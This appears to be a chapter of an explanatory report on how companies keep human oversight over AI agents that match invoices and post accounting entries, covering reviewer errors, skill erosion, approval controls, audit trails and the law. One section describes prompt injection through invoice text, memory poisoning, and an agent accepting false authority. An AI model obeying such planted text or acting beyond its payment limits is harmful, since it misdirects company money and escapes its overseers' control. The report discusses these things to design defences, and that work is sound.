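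Showing people more errors may keep them alert. Epping and colleagues tested this on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images in contests. Some images had known answers, which were used to give participants feedback and rank them. Either 20% or 50% of these images showed cancerous cells, while the share among the other images was always 20%. Participants who got the 50% version missed fewer of the cancerous cells among the other images. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses. Part of the improvement probably came from people being more willing to answer "cancerous", which would also produce more false alarms.

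Nobody in these studies tried this with invoices, but an accounts department could copy it by giving clerks 20 old invoices to check each week, half of them wrong, and showing them the right answers afterwards. At 45 seconds per invoice, the exercise takes 15 minutes.

Planting errors among live invoices can also measure how many errors reviewers catch. If they find 14 of 20, the estimated catch rate is 70%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. The estimate will be too high if the planted errors are easier to spot than the agent's own. The software must remove every planted error before posting. It must also keep the clerks' corrections of those errors out of the agent's memory, so that the agent doesn't learn from mistakes it didn't make.

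A second AI system could also do the checking. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to review AI-written summaries of companies' quarterly results, with a tool that showed one line of a financial statement at a time. When the researchers truthfully told the model how common errors were, it looked up more lines when the error rate was higher. So an AI reviewer's effort can also depend on how reliable it expects the draft to be.

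*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that models checking clinical notes had particular trouble noticing omissions, and five kinds of remedy didn't make them good enough to use. An AI reviewer might therefore confirm every figure on the box invoice and overlook a missing credit note. The doctors in Biro's experiment, by contrast, missed omissions and false statements about equally often.

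### When several people approve the same mistake

Adding reviewers is a less effective remedy than it seems. Epping and colleagues took the majority verdict of seven students on each image. This usually improved accuracy, but when one cell in ten was cancerous, the majority missed even more of them than the average student did. If each of three reviewers independently catches an error with probability p, a majority catches it with probability:

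p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

At p = 0.7 this is 78%, but at p = 0.3 it is 22%. When p is below 0.5, a majority vote does worse than a single reviewer.

A company can avoid this by letting a single objection stop a payment. Three reviewers who each catch 30% of errors would together catch 66%, if they miss errors independently of one another. Citibank had such a rule in August 2020, when it mistakenly sent about $894 million of its own money to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon.

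Citibank administered the loan and meant to pay the lenders only the interest due, about $7.8 million. Some lenders were exchanging their part of the loan for a new one. Cadwalader's *Second Circuit Rules in Favor of Citibank in Accidental $500m Transfer* explains that the staff had to enter a full repayment of the old loan in the bank's software to record the exchange. The principal was supposed to stay in the bank, in an internal account that the law firm Choate calls a "wash account".

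According to the trial court's ruling of February 2021, three people had to approve the transaction: one who entered it, another who checked it, and a senior manager who gave the final approval. To keep the principal inside the bank, they needed to set three fields on the screen. They set only one, and all three believed that was enough. The software displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but it didn't show the amount. Since the interest was supposed to leave, the warning looked normal.

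No AI was involved. If each of the three people had independently had a 30% chance of missing the error, all three would have missed it less than 3% of the time. But they misunderstood the software in the same way, so the second and third approvals added almost no protection. A different kind of check would have worked better. Choate notes that Citibank had already sent each lender a statement of the interest it would receive. Anyone who compared the total on those statements with the amount about to leave the bank would have found a difference of nearly $900 million.

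Recovering the money took more than two years. Some lenders returned their share, but others kept about $500 million, and the trial court ruled that they could because Revlon owed it to them. *2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win In $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight* (Hill, 2022) reports that an appeals court overturned this decision in September 2022. By that December, Citibank had settled with all ten remaining lenders, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*. A company that overpays a supplier can't count on a court to get the money back.

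### What changed when accountants used AI

Experiments with planted errors do not measure the benefits of using AI. Choi and Xie (2025), in *Human + AI in Accounting*, surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms. The firms used software that suggests a ledger account for each transaction, with a confidence score.

| Measure | Accountants who used AI, compared with others |
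|---|---|
| Clients supported per week | 55% more |
| Share of working time spent on data entry | 8.5 percentage points less |
| Time to close the month's books | 7.5 days less |
| Number of different ledger accounts in use | 12% more |

*Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), an economist's blog post about the paper, estimates that people who used AI extensively saved about 3.5 hours of data entry in a 40-hour week. They spent more time talking to clients and checking quality. The post also calculates that closing a month's books normally took about 21.6 days after the month ended, so a 7.5-day reduction is about a third.

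These comparisons don't prove that AI caused the gains, because the firms chose whether to use it. Well-organised firms may both close their books and adopt new software sooner. Choi and Xie acknowledge the problem in the registration of a follow-up experiment, for which they planned to recruit about 300 accountants and assign AI assistance to some of them. In a small pilot, accountants with assistance categorised transactions faster and more accurately than those without.

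The number of ledger accounts in use is also an indirect measure of quality. Using more accounts makes the books more detailed, for instance by separating bonuses from ordinary pay. But the number also rises when an agent puts boxes under "packaging" one month and "shipping materials" the next, which makes the books worse.

Most importantly for review, experienced accountants tended to step in when the software's confidence was low. *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff* (Murray, 2025) reports that junior staff were more likely to accept its suggestions even when it had marked them as uncertain. The trade publication CFO Dive quotes the researchers as saying that less experienced accountants may also underuse its suggestions. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* adds that accountants in general still tended to follow the software when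 it suggested differing categories for an uncertain transaction.

This weakens the case for sending invoices to review by confidence score alone. A doubtful invoice will reach a person, but a junior clerk may approve it anyway. According to the blog post, experienced accountants also used the software more selectively, relying on it more for sorting transactions and less for accruals. A company could therefore send low-confidence cases to senior staff and use high-confidence ones to train juniors. That would protect the ledger, but juniors would get little practice with hard cases.

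### How a firm lost a skill without noticing

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) studied a northern European accounting firm, which it calls AccComp. The firm had nearly 1,000 employees, and one of its units did the accounts of other companies. This work included accounting for fixed assets, such as machines and buildings. A company spreads the cost of a machine over several years, which accountants call depreciation, but in AccComp's country the books and the tax return follow different rules. If a company writes off €10,000 of a machine's cost in its books in the first year and €25,000 on its tax return, an accountant has to record the €15,000 difference and keep track of it in later years.

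In 2008, AccComp introduced software that did this automatically and produced finished tax reports. For seven years it worked almost perfectly. The researchers interviewed 16 people, most of them at AccComp, and reconstructed what happened to the accountants' skills in the meantime:

1. The accountants stopped following the calculations. The software could explain each step, but they rarely opened the explanations.
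2. They stopped keeping up with the rules. The vendor updated the software whenever tax law changed. AccComp sent one accountant to outside training and relied on that person to teach the others, but one of them recalled tuning out during the internal sessions.
3. They stopped checking the reports, although they were legally responsible for them. When the tax office asked questions, one accountant copied and pasted the answers that the software suggested.
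4. The managers stopped worrying about skills. Work was faster, the tax office had fewer queries, and nobody tested what the accountants still knew.

The reports stayed correct, so nothing revealed the loss. The software's explanations may even have contributed to it. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues argue that the accountants felt safe relying on the software partly because they could look up an explanation if they needed one.

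In 2015, managers replaced the software with a general accounting system to simplify AccComp's IT. The new system couldn't handle fixed assets in the same way, and the one accountant with up-to-date training left soon afterwards. Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking why balance sheets didn't match. Nobody had recorded the depreciation differences. The accountants hadn't known that the old software was doing this, or that anyone needed to. AccComp had to call in consultants from the old software's vendor to trace the missing amounts.

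Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe the process as a loop. Software makes a hard task easier, so people pay less attention to the task and their skill declines. The task then seems even harder without the software, so they rely on it more. Both the accountants and their managers were caught in this loop, so neither could warn the other.

This case covers one firm, which the researchers found because the problem had already caused trouble, so it can't show how often such losses happen. AccComp also had seven years of faster work before the trouble came. As Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept, losing a skill is harmless if nobody will need it again. But AccComp's accountants still signed the reports, and people can't sensibly take responsibility for reports they are unable to judge.

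AccComp could at least buy back the knowledge it had lost from a vendor that understood the tax rules. If a company's clerks forget why it pays for surplus boxes, the vendor of its invoice agent can't tell them, because the vendor never knew the reason.

### When an organisation removes the checks

AccComp's accountants stayed in place but stopped checking. The Australian government went further and removed most of the human checks in Robodebt, a scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 to find people who had been overpaid welfare. Payments depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office recorded income for the whole year. Staff had previously investigated mismatches between the two before claiming money back. Under Robodebt, software often divided the year's income evenly among the fortnights and demanded repayment unless the person could prove the result wrong.

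Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The software would average the year's $13,000 to $500 a fortnight and treat the student as having hidden that amount in every fortnight of the claim.

The scheme made such demands on hundreds of thousands of people. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated by averaging had no legal basis. In July 2023 the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme found it neither fair nor legal.

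Robodebt's software applied a fixed rule and did not learn. The rule itself was wrong, and officials were also at fault because they started the scheme even though government lawyers had doubted that averaging was lawful. The case therefore offers no evidence about how well people check AI output or how agents learn.

The Robodebt case does apply to invoice matching in one respect. A difference between two records, such as 105 boxes billed and 100 ordered, is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show which record is wrong or whether either one is. Without reviewers, only the people an error harms can report it, and many people paid Robodebt demands for money they didn't owe. A learning agent that treated undisputed payments as approvals would have counted them as evidence that income averaging worked.

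### The agent depends on the people it replaces

An agent that learns from corrections needs people who can recognise a wrong entry and know the right one, but it gives them less practice as it improves. Suppose four clerks review an agent that makes 50 errors a month, spread evenly over ten kinds of exception. If each error goes to one clerk, each clerk gets an error of each kind slightly more than once a month. When the agent makes only ten errors a month, each clerk gets one of each kind about once every four months, and may not notice it even then.

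Experienced clerks can draw on what they learned before the agent arrived, but new ones can't. Beginners learn what a normal invoice looks like by doing data entry and routine coding. Choi and Xie's accountants saved time mainly on this kind of work. Watching an agent do it may teach beginners less than doing it themselves. *Trusting the Tool* cites research on office work in which people who got fluent help from a language model felt they understood a great deal but learned the least.

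CFO Upside's *Where CFOs Draw the Line on AI Authority* describes Garner Health, which has close to 750 employees and four people in accounting. Its finance chief says that the company uses Claude for everything from bank reconciliations to the monthly close, and that the staff still need to understand "what good looks like". They presumably learned this by doing the work that Claude now does. If one of them leaves, the company can hire another experienced accountant only as long as other employers are still training accountants.

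It is less clear how much clerical employment has fallen because of AI. In 2024 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the number of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks would decline slowly, by about 5% over the ten years to 2033, largely because of software. The forecast predates most of today's agents. Choi and Xie's results concern hours and output rather than jobs. In their survey, 62% of accountants were worried about errors and 37% about job stability. Accountants who used AI supported more clients, so a firm with enough demand could keep all its staff.

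Total employment figures could also hide the problem. A company that keeps its ten experienced clerks and hires no trainees shows no job losses for years. When the clerks retire, it has no one trained to replace them.

### Keeping people able to correct the agent

Clerks can guard against automation bias by deciding on an entry before they see the agent's proposal. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), US military cadets and members of the public made an identification, then saw an AI suggestion and could change their answer. The rate of switching to a wrong suggestion was 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. Deciding first may not explain these low rates, because the study compared the two groups without varying the order. It also left out errors of omission.

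At the speeds *MADP* reports, having clerks do all 1,000 invoices by hand before they see the agent's versions would take about 21 hours a month more than just reviewing those versions, which would cancel most of the benefit of having an agent. Doing only 50 by hand would add about an hour. It would also give the clerks practice and show how often they disagree with the agent when it hasn't influenced them.

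For invoices that clerks review in the usual way, the agent could show, next to its proposal, the kind of counterexample that *Learning from Accountants* recommends. Last month's water bill supports the coding of this month's, but it doesn't help the clerk notice that this month's is for a different property. Counterexamples haven't been properly tested with invoices. The research cited in *Trusting the Tool* is somewhat encouraging, because explanations reduced over-reliance when they made the output easy to verify, although in other cases they increased it. The counterexample should therefore come with the document that shows whether the proposal is right, such as the goods receipt.

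The best evidence that manual work can restore a lost skill comes from AccComp. After the software was gone, the firm's accountants worked through old client files to learn how it had calculated depreciation. They rebuilt the calculations in Excel, studied the tax rules and wrote manuals. Managers organised workshops on example cases and made training compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, skills were clearly improving. One accountant said that checking the figures by hand was painstaking but made the process clear. There was no comparison group, and the accountants had little choice but to relearn the work, because clients were waiting for correct reports.

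Regular manual work should cost less than an emergency of this kind. If a company processes 100 of its 1,000 monthly invoices by hand instead of reviewing the agent's version, it spends about two extra hours, or $83 at $40 an hour. A random selection would be mostly easy invoices, so the company should include some old exceptions with known answers. Trainees could work through pairs of cases that look alike but need different treatment, such as a surplus that the warehouse kept and one that it sent back.

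Rotation would address a different weakness at AccComp, where only one accountant had up-to-date training and then left. If clerks take turns handling exceptions and attending training, the company loses less when one of them leaves. AccComp didn't try this while it had the old software, so the case shows a need for rotation but not that it works. Rotation also divides the remaining practice among more people. With only ten errors a month to correct, rotating eight clerks instead of four would halve the number each one sees, unless the company adds old exceptions for practice.

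## What controls does an agent need before it can post entries or pay?

A clerk who recognises a wrong entry also needs a chance to stop it. While an agent only proposes actions, the clerk has that chance with every invoice they review. Once the agent can post entries to the ledger or pay suppliers, its mistakes can take effect before anyone checks them.

Repetition makes those mistakes expensive. Suppose a company handles 100,000 invoices a year, or about 400 each working day, and its agent has learned from the box correction to pay every supplier's invoice in full. If this overpays 2% of invoices by $92.00 each, the company loses:

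8 invoices × $92.00 = $736 a day

After 60 working days the loss is $44,160. A clerk with the same mistaken belief who handled a tenth of the invoices would have cost the company about $4,400. If the company had let the agent use its new rule only ten times before someone checked the results, the loss would have stopped at $920.

An entry is also easier to undo than a payment. An accountant can cancel a wrong entry by posting a second one for the opposite amount. A payment comes back only if the bank can still stop it or the recipient returns it, and Citibank needed more than two years to settle with Revlon's lenders. An agent can therefore start with parked entries, which the accounting software saves but leaves out of the balances until a person posts them. The company can later allow the agent to post entries, and only after that, if at all, to make payments.

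### Fraud aimed at the agent

Fraudsters have long sent companies false invoices. The three-way match stops many of them, because an invoice for goods that nobody ordered has no matching purchase order or goods receipt. The match gives less protection for advice, repairs and subscriptions, because there is no delivery for a warehouse to count.

In a second type of fraud, the debt is genuine and only the bank account has been changed. To catch it, the company has to compare the account on the invoice with the one in its supplier records. If they differ, someone should phone the supplier on a number the company already had, because the number on the invoice may be the fraudster's. The agent shouldn't have permission to change supplier records.

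Agents give attackers a new way in, because they read whatever a document contains. An invoice can include text meant for the model instead of the clerk, such as a statement that the manager has already approved the payment. Security researchers call this prompt injection. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, from Amazon's cloud business, explains that language models don't reliably distinguish commands from data, because both reach the model as tokens. It recommends treating the model as an untrusted part of the system.

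Models can accept false authority even when nobody is attacking them, as Claude Fable 5 did with the charity's restricted money. That mistake suggests that a company shouldn't rely on the model to refuse a fraudster's requests, although it doesn't show how often a fraudster would succeed.

Software that screens documents for such instructions helps, but a high success rate can give false comfort. If a filter stops each attempt with probability b, and attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of n gets through is:

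1 − bⁿ

| Share of attempts the filter stops | Chance that one of 100 gets through |
|---|---|
| 95% | 99.4% |
| 99% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 10% |

Real attempts aren't independent, because a fraudster can change the wording after each failure and reuse whatever works. A filter's score on a fixed set of old attacks may therefore be too optimistic. The company also needs limits that still apply when the filter fails.

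A false lesson in memory is more dangerous than a false instruction in one invoice, because the agent can apply it long afterwards to documents that contain nothing suspicious. If the agent writes its own notes from what it reads, it could turn text in a supplier's document into a rule. The software can prevent this by recording where each lesson came from and accepting lessons only from signed-in staff.

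That doesn't help if a fraudster deceives a member of staff, who then corrects the agent in good faith. The agent should therefore never learn certain facts from corrections. A supplier's bank account, for example, belongs in the supplier record, where changing it requires a phone call, and the agent should have to look it up there every time.

### Limits outside the model

An earlier section described the stages of independence in the framework AWS published in July 2026 for SAP's accounting software. The framework also shows how a company can limit what an agent does without trusting the model. A scheduled program looks for new exceptions, by default every five minutes. The agent finds the written procedure for that kind of exception, reads the records in SAP and requests an action, such as posting an entry for $1,932.00. A gateway, a separate program between the agent and SAP, checks the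 request against the company's rules before passing it on.

According to Help Net Security, the gateway checks who is making the request, which tool and record it involves, and the circumstances, and refuses anything that no rule permits. In the example, a rule lets the agent read any purchase order but post journal entries only below $50,000. If an invoice causes the model to attempt a $60,000 entry, the gateway still refuses it. AWS also leaves actions that the rules never allow off the agent's list of tools, so the model isn't told about them.

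Segregation of duties means that no one person or system may request, approve and carry out the same payment. This is harder to enforce when an agent uses a clerk's login, because the records then show one user doing everything. In the AWS framework, the agent has its own account. When a person intervenes, the system passes that person's verified identity to SAP, so the log separates what the agent did from what the person approved.

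An accounts payable department could divide the work like this, using the AWS example for the agent's posting limit:

| Identity | May | May not |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent | Read orders, receipts and invoices; post entries below $50,000 | Change supplier records or limits; approve or release payments |
| Clerk | Correct and approve entries | Change limits; release payments |
| Supplier-records staff | Change bank details after a phone call | Post invoices; release payments |
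| Payments manager | Release payments that others have prepared | Create invoices; change bank details |
| System administrator | Change limits, with a second person's approval | Post entries; release payments |

The $50,000 limit restricts only the size of each entry. The agent could still post a wrong entry for $1,932, or a thousand entries of $49,000 each, $49 million in total. AWS customers write these rules in Cedar, a language that leaves out operations that depend on stored totals, partly to keep the rules easy to analyse. So other software would have to keep a daily total and stop the agent at a set limit, for example $200,000.

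The information a rule relies on also has to come from a source the model can't alter. In AWS's example of an online shop, the customer's status comes from a signed identity token, while the order quantity comes from the model's request. A rule for invoices could use the amount the agent submits, because the gateway will pass on that same amount. But if the rule applies only to approved suppliers, the gateway should check the supplier's status in the company's database.

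People can also weaken a limit by accident when they edit it. In an AWS example, a rule blocked bulk discounts on limited-edition products until someone added a condition that restricted the block to orders above 200 units. The new rule permits a discount on a 73-unit order that the old one would have blocked, even though the extra condition makes it look stricter. AWS's software compares the two versions mathematically and reports that the new one is more permissive. If someone changed a block on payments to new suppliers so that it applied only above $10,000, the same comparison could alert a finance manager, who would still have to decide whether the change was wise.

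Limits can't correct a bad procedure either. ERP Today's *AWS Is Giving SAP Agents a Rulebook for ERP Exceptions* notes that many companies have outdated procedures and informal rules that only experienced staff know. The agent that skipped the review of a $45,000 consulting invoice was following such a procedure. A gateway with a $50,000 limit would have let that entry through, while the $25,000 limit in the company's current policy would have stopped it.

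At the manufacturer that uses the framework, the agent only parks entries. ERP Today reports that work on more than 1,000 purchase orders used to take over 30 days of manual effort in each close and now takes minutes per order. The saving may be smaller than it looks, because the first figure is a total and the second is per order. At five minutes each, 1,000 orders would take about 83 hours if the agent handled them one after another. The reported figures come from AWS, which sells the service, and they measure speed rather than errors or fraud.

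### Tying an approval to one payment

An approval protects the company only if the payment sent is the one the person approved. Suppose a manager approves an invoice on Monday and somebody changes the supplier's bank account on Tuesday. If the approval refers only to the invoice number, a payment on Wednesday will go to the new account and still count as approved.

The software can prevent this by storing a fingerprint of the approved payment:

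F = H(supplier, bank account, currency, amount, invoice number)

H is a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes completely if a single character changes. Just before paying, the software recalculates the code from the payment it is about to send and refuses to send it if the two codes differ. Changing the amount from $1,932.00 to $1,932.01 would cancel the approval. The approval should also expire after a few days and work only once.

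The fingerprint can't help if the manager approved a fraudster's account. The approval screen should therefore take the payee, account and amount from the payment software rather than from the agent's summary, and mark any account the company hasn't paid before.

AWS warns that asking people to approve everything causes approval fatigue, in which they accept requests without considering them. Coupa's payment batches averaged 171 payments, and reviewing a batch of that size at 45 seconds per payment would take more than two hours. A manager could instead examine the new payees, changed accounts and unusual amounts in each batch, plus a few random payments.

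### How often do people design a human approval step?

Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, looked for human approval in automations built with n8n. Users of this platform, many of them not programmers, connect blocks such as "read e-mail", "ask the model" and "update the database". The researchers collected 6,003 public templates that use language models and followed the connections from each model block for up to six steps to see whether its output could reach an outside service.

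| What lies between the model and an outside action | Templates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks or other program logic | 2,509 | 41.8% |
| Nothing that checks or controls the output | 1,592 | 26.5% |
| A person | 167 | 2.8% |
| No path to an outside action found | 1,363 | 22.7% |
| No traceable model block | 372 | 6.2% |

In 68.3% of the templates, the model's output could reach an outside service without an explicit human step. The 2.8% may be too high, because the researchers counted a template as human-controlled if even one of its paths included a person. But they may also have missed some human steps, because they recognised them only by clear signs such as the words "wait for approval".

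The study shows that someone who starts from a public template will usually have to add a human approval step. It doesn't show that 68% of companies let models pay invoices, because the figures describe template designs, and outside actions include sending a chat message or adding a row to a spreadsheet. Public templates are also often examples or tutorials, and a company may add an approval step before using one.

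One of the templates tracks invoice payments. A user uploads an invoice, text-recognition software reads it, and Claude extracts the fields. Ordinary code then repairs the format, looks for duplicates and compares the invoice with a database. Ambiguous cases go to a person, who marks the invoice as paid or unpaid, or archives it. Tang and colleagues note that these checks catch malformed and duplicate records but don't show whether the model read the invoice correctly. A wrong amount in the right format could pass every check and never reach a person.

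Another template sends a model's draft to a reviewer and has separate paths for approval, rejection and no answer. If nobody answers in time, it alerts a manager. A payment system also needs a separate path for no answer, because if it treated no answer as approval, it would make unreviewed payments whenever the reviewer was away.

The templates were also weak at handling errors. Only 684 of them, or 11%, had error handling that the researchers could link to the model's output. Across all the error-handling settings they found, 34% made the software retry and 2% made it stop with an error. Retrying is harmless when the software is reading an invoice, but retrying a payment can pay the invoice twice, because the bank may have accepted the first request and only its reply was lost. An approval that works only once prevents this.

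### Who may teach the agent?

COSO, a body sponsored by five accounting and auditing associations, publishes the framework that companies most often use to assess their financial controls. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) recommends that people who can configure an AI system should not also approve or review its output. This separation is fairly easy with ordinary software, because a specialist occasionally changes the settings and clerks use the result.

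A learning agent breaks the separation of duties. When a clerk changes 100 boxes to 105, the correction settles that invoice and changes how the agent treats later ones. The next time a surplus arrives, the same clerk may approve a proposal the agent based on what the clerk taught it. If the clerk taught it something wrong, the clerk is the person least likely to notice.

Letting the same person correct the agent and approve its work gives a dishonest employee an opportunity. A clerk could teach the agent to accept inflated quantities from a friend's company and then approve the resulting invoices. The log would show a proposal by the agent and an approval by a person, which looks like two independent decisions although both came from the clerk.

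The company can restore the separation of duties by applying the corrected amount to the current invoice at once, but requiring a second person to approve any lasting rule before the agent uses it. Suppose a company processes 1,000 invoices a month, and 40 corrections suggest ten lasting rules. If a manager needs ten minutes to review each rule, the reviews take 100 minutes a month. At the same rate, a company with 100,000 invoices a year would need about 14 hours a month. Clerks may have to repeat a correction while its rule awaits approval, so the agent learns more slowly than vendors advertise.

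Sending every lesson to a manager would also invite the approval fatigue that AWS describes. COSO asks for human checks in proportion to the risk, which suggests different treatment for different lessons:

| What the lesson changes | Before it takes effect |
|---|---|
| Wording of notes to suppliers | Nothing; someone reviews a sample later |
| Where to find a field on one supplier's invoice | Automatic tests on that supplier's old invoices |
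| Ledger account, tax code or cost centre | A second person accepts it |
| When to pay for a surplus or a higher price | A manager accepts it after tests on old cases |
| Bank account, approval limit or the agent's own permissions | The agent may not learn it |

If a small firm has only one clerk, its owner or outside accountant could accept the lessons once a week. If that is too much work, the firm can let the agent learn wording and layouts but keep payment rules fixed.

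As another safeguard, the software can send each proposal to a reviewer who didn't write the rules behind it. This requires the agent to store corrections as rules and list the ones it used for each proposal. It is impossible if the agent is retrained on the corrections instead, because nobody can tell which clerk's correction produced a particular output.

Daily retraining would also require someone to approve a new model every day. COSO's guidance allows either people or software to carry out the independent check of a change. A controller could therefore approve a fixed set of old invoices and a minimum score, and software could apply that test every night. Clerks whose corrections train the model must not be able to edit the test. If a vendor does the retraining, the company needs advance notice of changes or its own test of each version, because otherwise the vendor could change how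 the agent handles the company's accounts before the company knows.

### A learned rule as a controlled change

Programmers and accountants already have a method for changing important systems, called change control. They record who asked for a change and why, test it, have someone else approve it and keep the old version. COSO's guidance extends this to the prompts, thresholds and document collections of AI systems. A learned rule has the same effect as a line in a prompt, so it needs the same record. For the box invoice, it might read:

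| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | Pay for surplus units that the warehouse has counted and kept |
| Scope | Packaging suppliers; surplus of up to 10% |
| Proposed by | The clerk who corrected the invoice |
| Owner | Accounts payable manager |
| Grounds | The invoice, order, goods receipt and clerk's reason |
| Version | 2, replacing "pay for the quantity ordered" |
| Dates | In force from 1 November; review after six months |
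| Way back | Restore version 1 and list every entry made under version 2 |

The owner is responsible for keeping the rule correct. Without an owner, a rule can stay in use after the contract or policy behind it has ended, because nothing prompts the agent to question it. The scope keeps the agent from applying a rule it learned about boxes to surplus laptops.

Before the rule takes effect, the software should run it on cases with known answers, as ESCROW does for the Canadian bank. The cases should include the original box invoice, a surplus that the warehouse returned and a bill with a higher price than the order. "Pay the supplier's invoice in full" would fail on the last two, so the company would find the mistake before it cost any money.

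COSO gives a similar example of a reconciliation agent that posts entries automatically when its confidence reaches a set threshold. Changing the threshold requires approval from several people and logged evidence, and someone then checks a sample of the entries posted under the new setting. The company could treat the first ten uses of a new rule the same way.

Rolling back a bad rule has to include correcting the ledger as well as the agent. If each entry records the version number of every rule used to create it, one search finds all the entries that the bad rule affected, and an accountant can reverse them. The software should also mark the old cases as unreliable, or the agent could infer the deleted rule from them again.

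In AWS's framework, business teams can change the agent's procedures without a programmer. This makes it easier to keep the procedures up to date, but changing one sentence can redirect thousands of invoices. These edits are safe only if they go through the same approval and tests as learned rules. No one who can edit the procedures should be able to change the gateway's limits.

After release, the company has to watch for rules that stop working. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* suggests monitoring transaction volumes, transaction sizes and the percentage of outputs that people override. A sudden rise in overrides is a useful warning, but a fall may only mean that clerks have stopped checking the outputs.

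### What the law requires

Section 13(b)(2)(B) of the US Securities Exchange Act requires companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission to have internal accounting controls, whatever technology carries them out. These controls must give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's authorization, that the company records them properly, that only authorized people or systems can reach its assets, and that it regularly compares its records with the assets it actually has. An agent that pays without any authorization from management would violate the company's controls even if every payment were correct.

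Under section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer must certify in each annual and quarterly report that they are responsible for internal controls and have evaluated them. Section 404 requires management to assess controls over financial reporting every year, and the auditors of larger companies must give their own opinion. The chief executive can't pass responsibility for these controls to an agent's vendor.

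Help Net Security says Sarbanes-Oxley controls require the log to separate the agent's actions from human approvals. The Act itself doesn't mention agents or prescribe such a log. The requirement arises because a company has to show that its controls work, and it can't show that a person approved a payment if the log records the agent and the person under the same name.

COSO's guidance isn't law either, but it helps to show how the evidence a company needs depends on the kind of review it does. If software matches entries to documents and a manager approves them using only the software's output, the company is relying on the AI as part of its control. It should then keep the prompt, settings and model version, explain how it chose samples, and record how it resolved exceptions. If the manager independently repeats all or a sample of the matches, the company may need less evidence about the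 AI. A clerk who opens the goods receipt for the box invoice therefore makes an error less likely and can also reduce the evidence the company needs to keep.

The settings of an agent that learns include the rules stored in its memory. A company that keeps the prompt and model version but not those rules can't reconstruct why the agent paid for 105 boxes in March and 100 in April.

European law can require human involvement, but that requirement may not cover ordinary invoice matching. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes about a person without human involvement, if they have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree. A decision about a company's invoice isn't normally a decision about a person. But a freelance designer is a person, so Article 22 could well apply if an agent alone refused to pay for three months of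 the designer's work.

The article allows such decisions when a contract requires them, when the law authorizes them or when the person explicitly consents. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person must be able to request human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A company can't avoid the article by having a clerk click "approve" without looking. European data protection regulators expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the outcome.

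The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include software that assesses people's creditworthiness or makes decisions about workers, but not software that matches invoices. The classification depends on what the system is for, so an agent can become high-risk if a company gives it a new purpose. For example, an invoice agent records which clerk made each correction and how long it took. If the company used the agent to evaluate the clerks' performance from these records, the agent could come under the Act's rules on managing workers.

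Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override their output and stop them. Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning in use to reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later outputs. An agent that learns from its own unreviewed entries poses this risk. A company whose agent falls outside the Act still has good reason to follow both articles.

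### Records that people can challenge

An audit trail is a record of who or what took each step, why, and with whose approval. In AWS's framework it includes the agent's stated reasoning, each request to a tool, the identity behind it, any referral to a person, that person's decision and the result. The system can add records but can't change or delete old ones. SAP's *ERP Automation at scale* advises companies to log every action an AI system starts and to name the people who may approve or override it.

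An audit trail can show what happened without showing that it was right. If the agent wrote "quantity confirmed by warehouse", the log proves only that the model produced those words, and a reviewer needs the goods receipt to verify the confirmation. The trail should therefore link to the original documents as they were at the time, and the agent should not have permission to write to the trail directly.

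The British Post Office case shows how much harm an organisation can cause when it treats its computer records as beyond question. In 1999 the Post Office began using Fujitsu's Horizon accounting system in branches run by subpostmasters. Faults in the software made money appear to be missing from their accounts. According to BCS (2025), the British professional body for computing, more than 900 subpostmasters were wrongfully prosecuted between 1999 and 2015, many of them for theft and false accounting.

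Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) describes the ordeal as "disastrous". Some people had to answer for small alleged losses, while others went to prison. Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* reports that some victims took their own lives. By 30 September 2026 the government had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 claimants, or roughly £120,000 each on average, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

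Faulty software, the Post Office's conduct and the law all contributed to these prosecutions. RTÉ's *UK Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* reports that the inquiry found a number of senior people knew the original system could make errors. The Post Office still presented its data as accurate when it prosecuted people. Courts also presumed that computer evidence was accurate. BCS and other organisations have called for a review of that presumption, and the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on it in 2025.

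An accounts department could repeat the Horizon mistake on a smaller scale, although Horizon had no AI and did not learn. If a payment goes to a fraudster and the log shows that a clerk approved it, the company may blame the clerk. The clerk should be able to see what the approval screen displayed at the time, including whether it marked the bank account as new. If the agent learns, this requires the company to keep the old version of the agent and its memory, because the current version may give a different answer to the same invoice.

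Suppliers need a way to object too. Someone who didn't make the original decision should review the complaint and have the authority to reverse that decision. The reviewer also needs access to evidence other than the agent's account of what happened. If the box supplier disputes a payment of $1,840.00, the reviewer should ask the warehouse how many boxes it kept.
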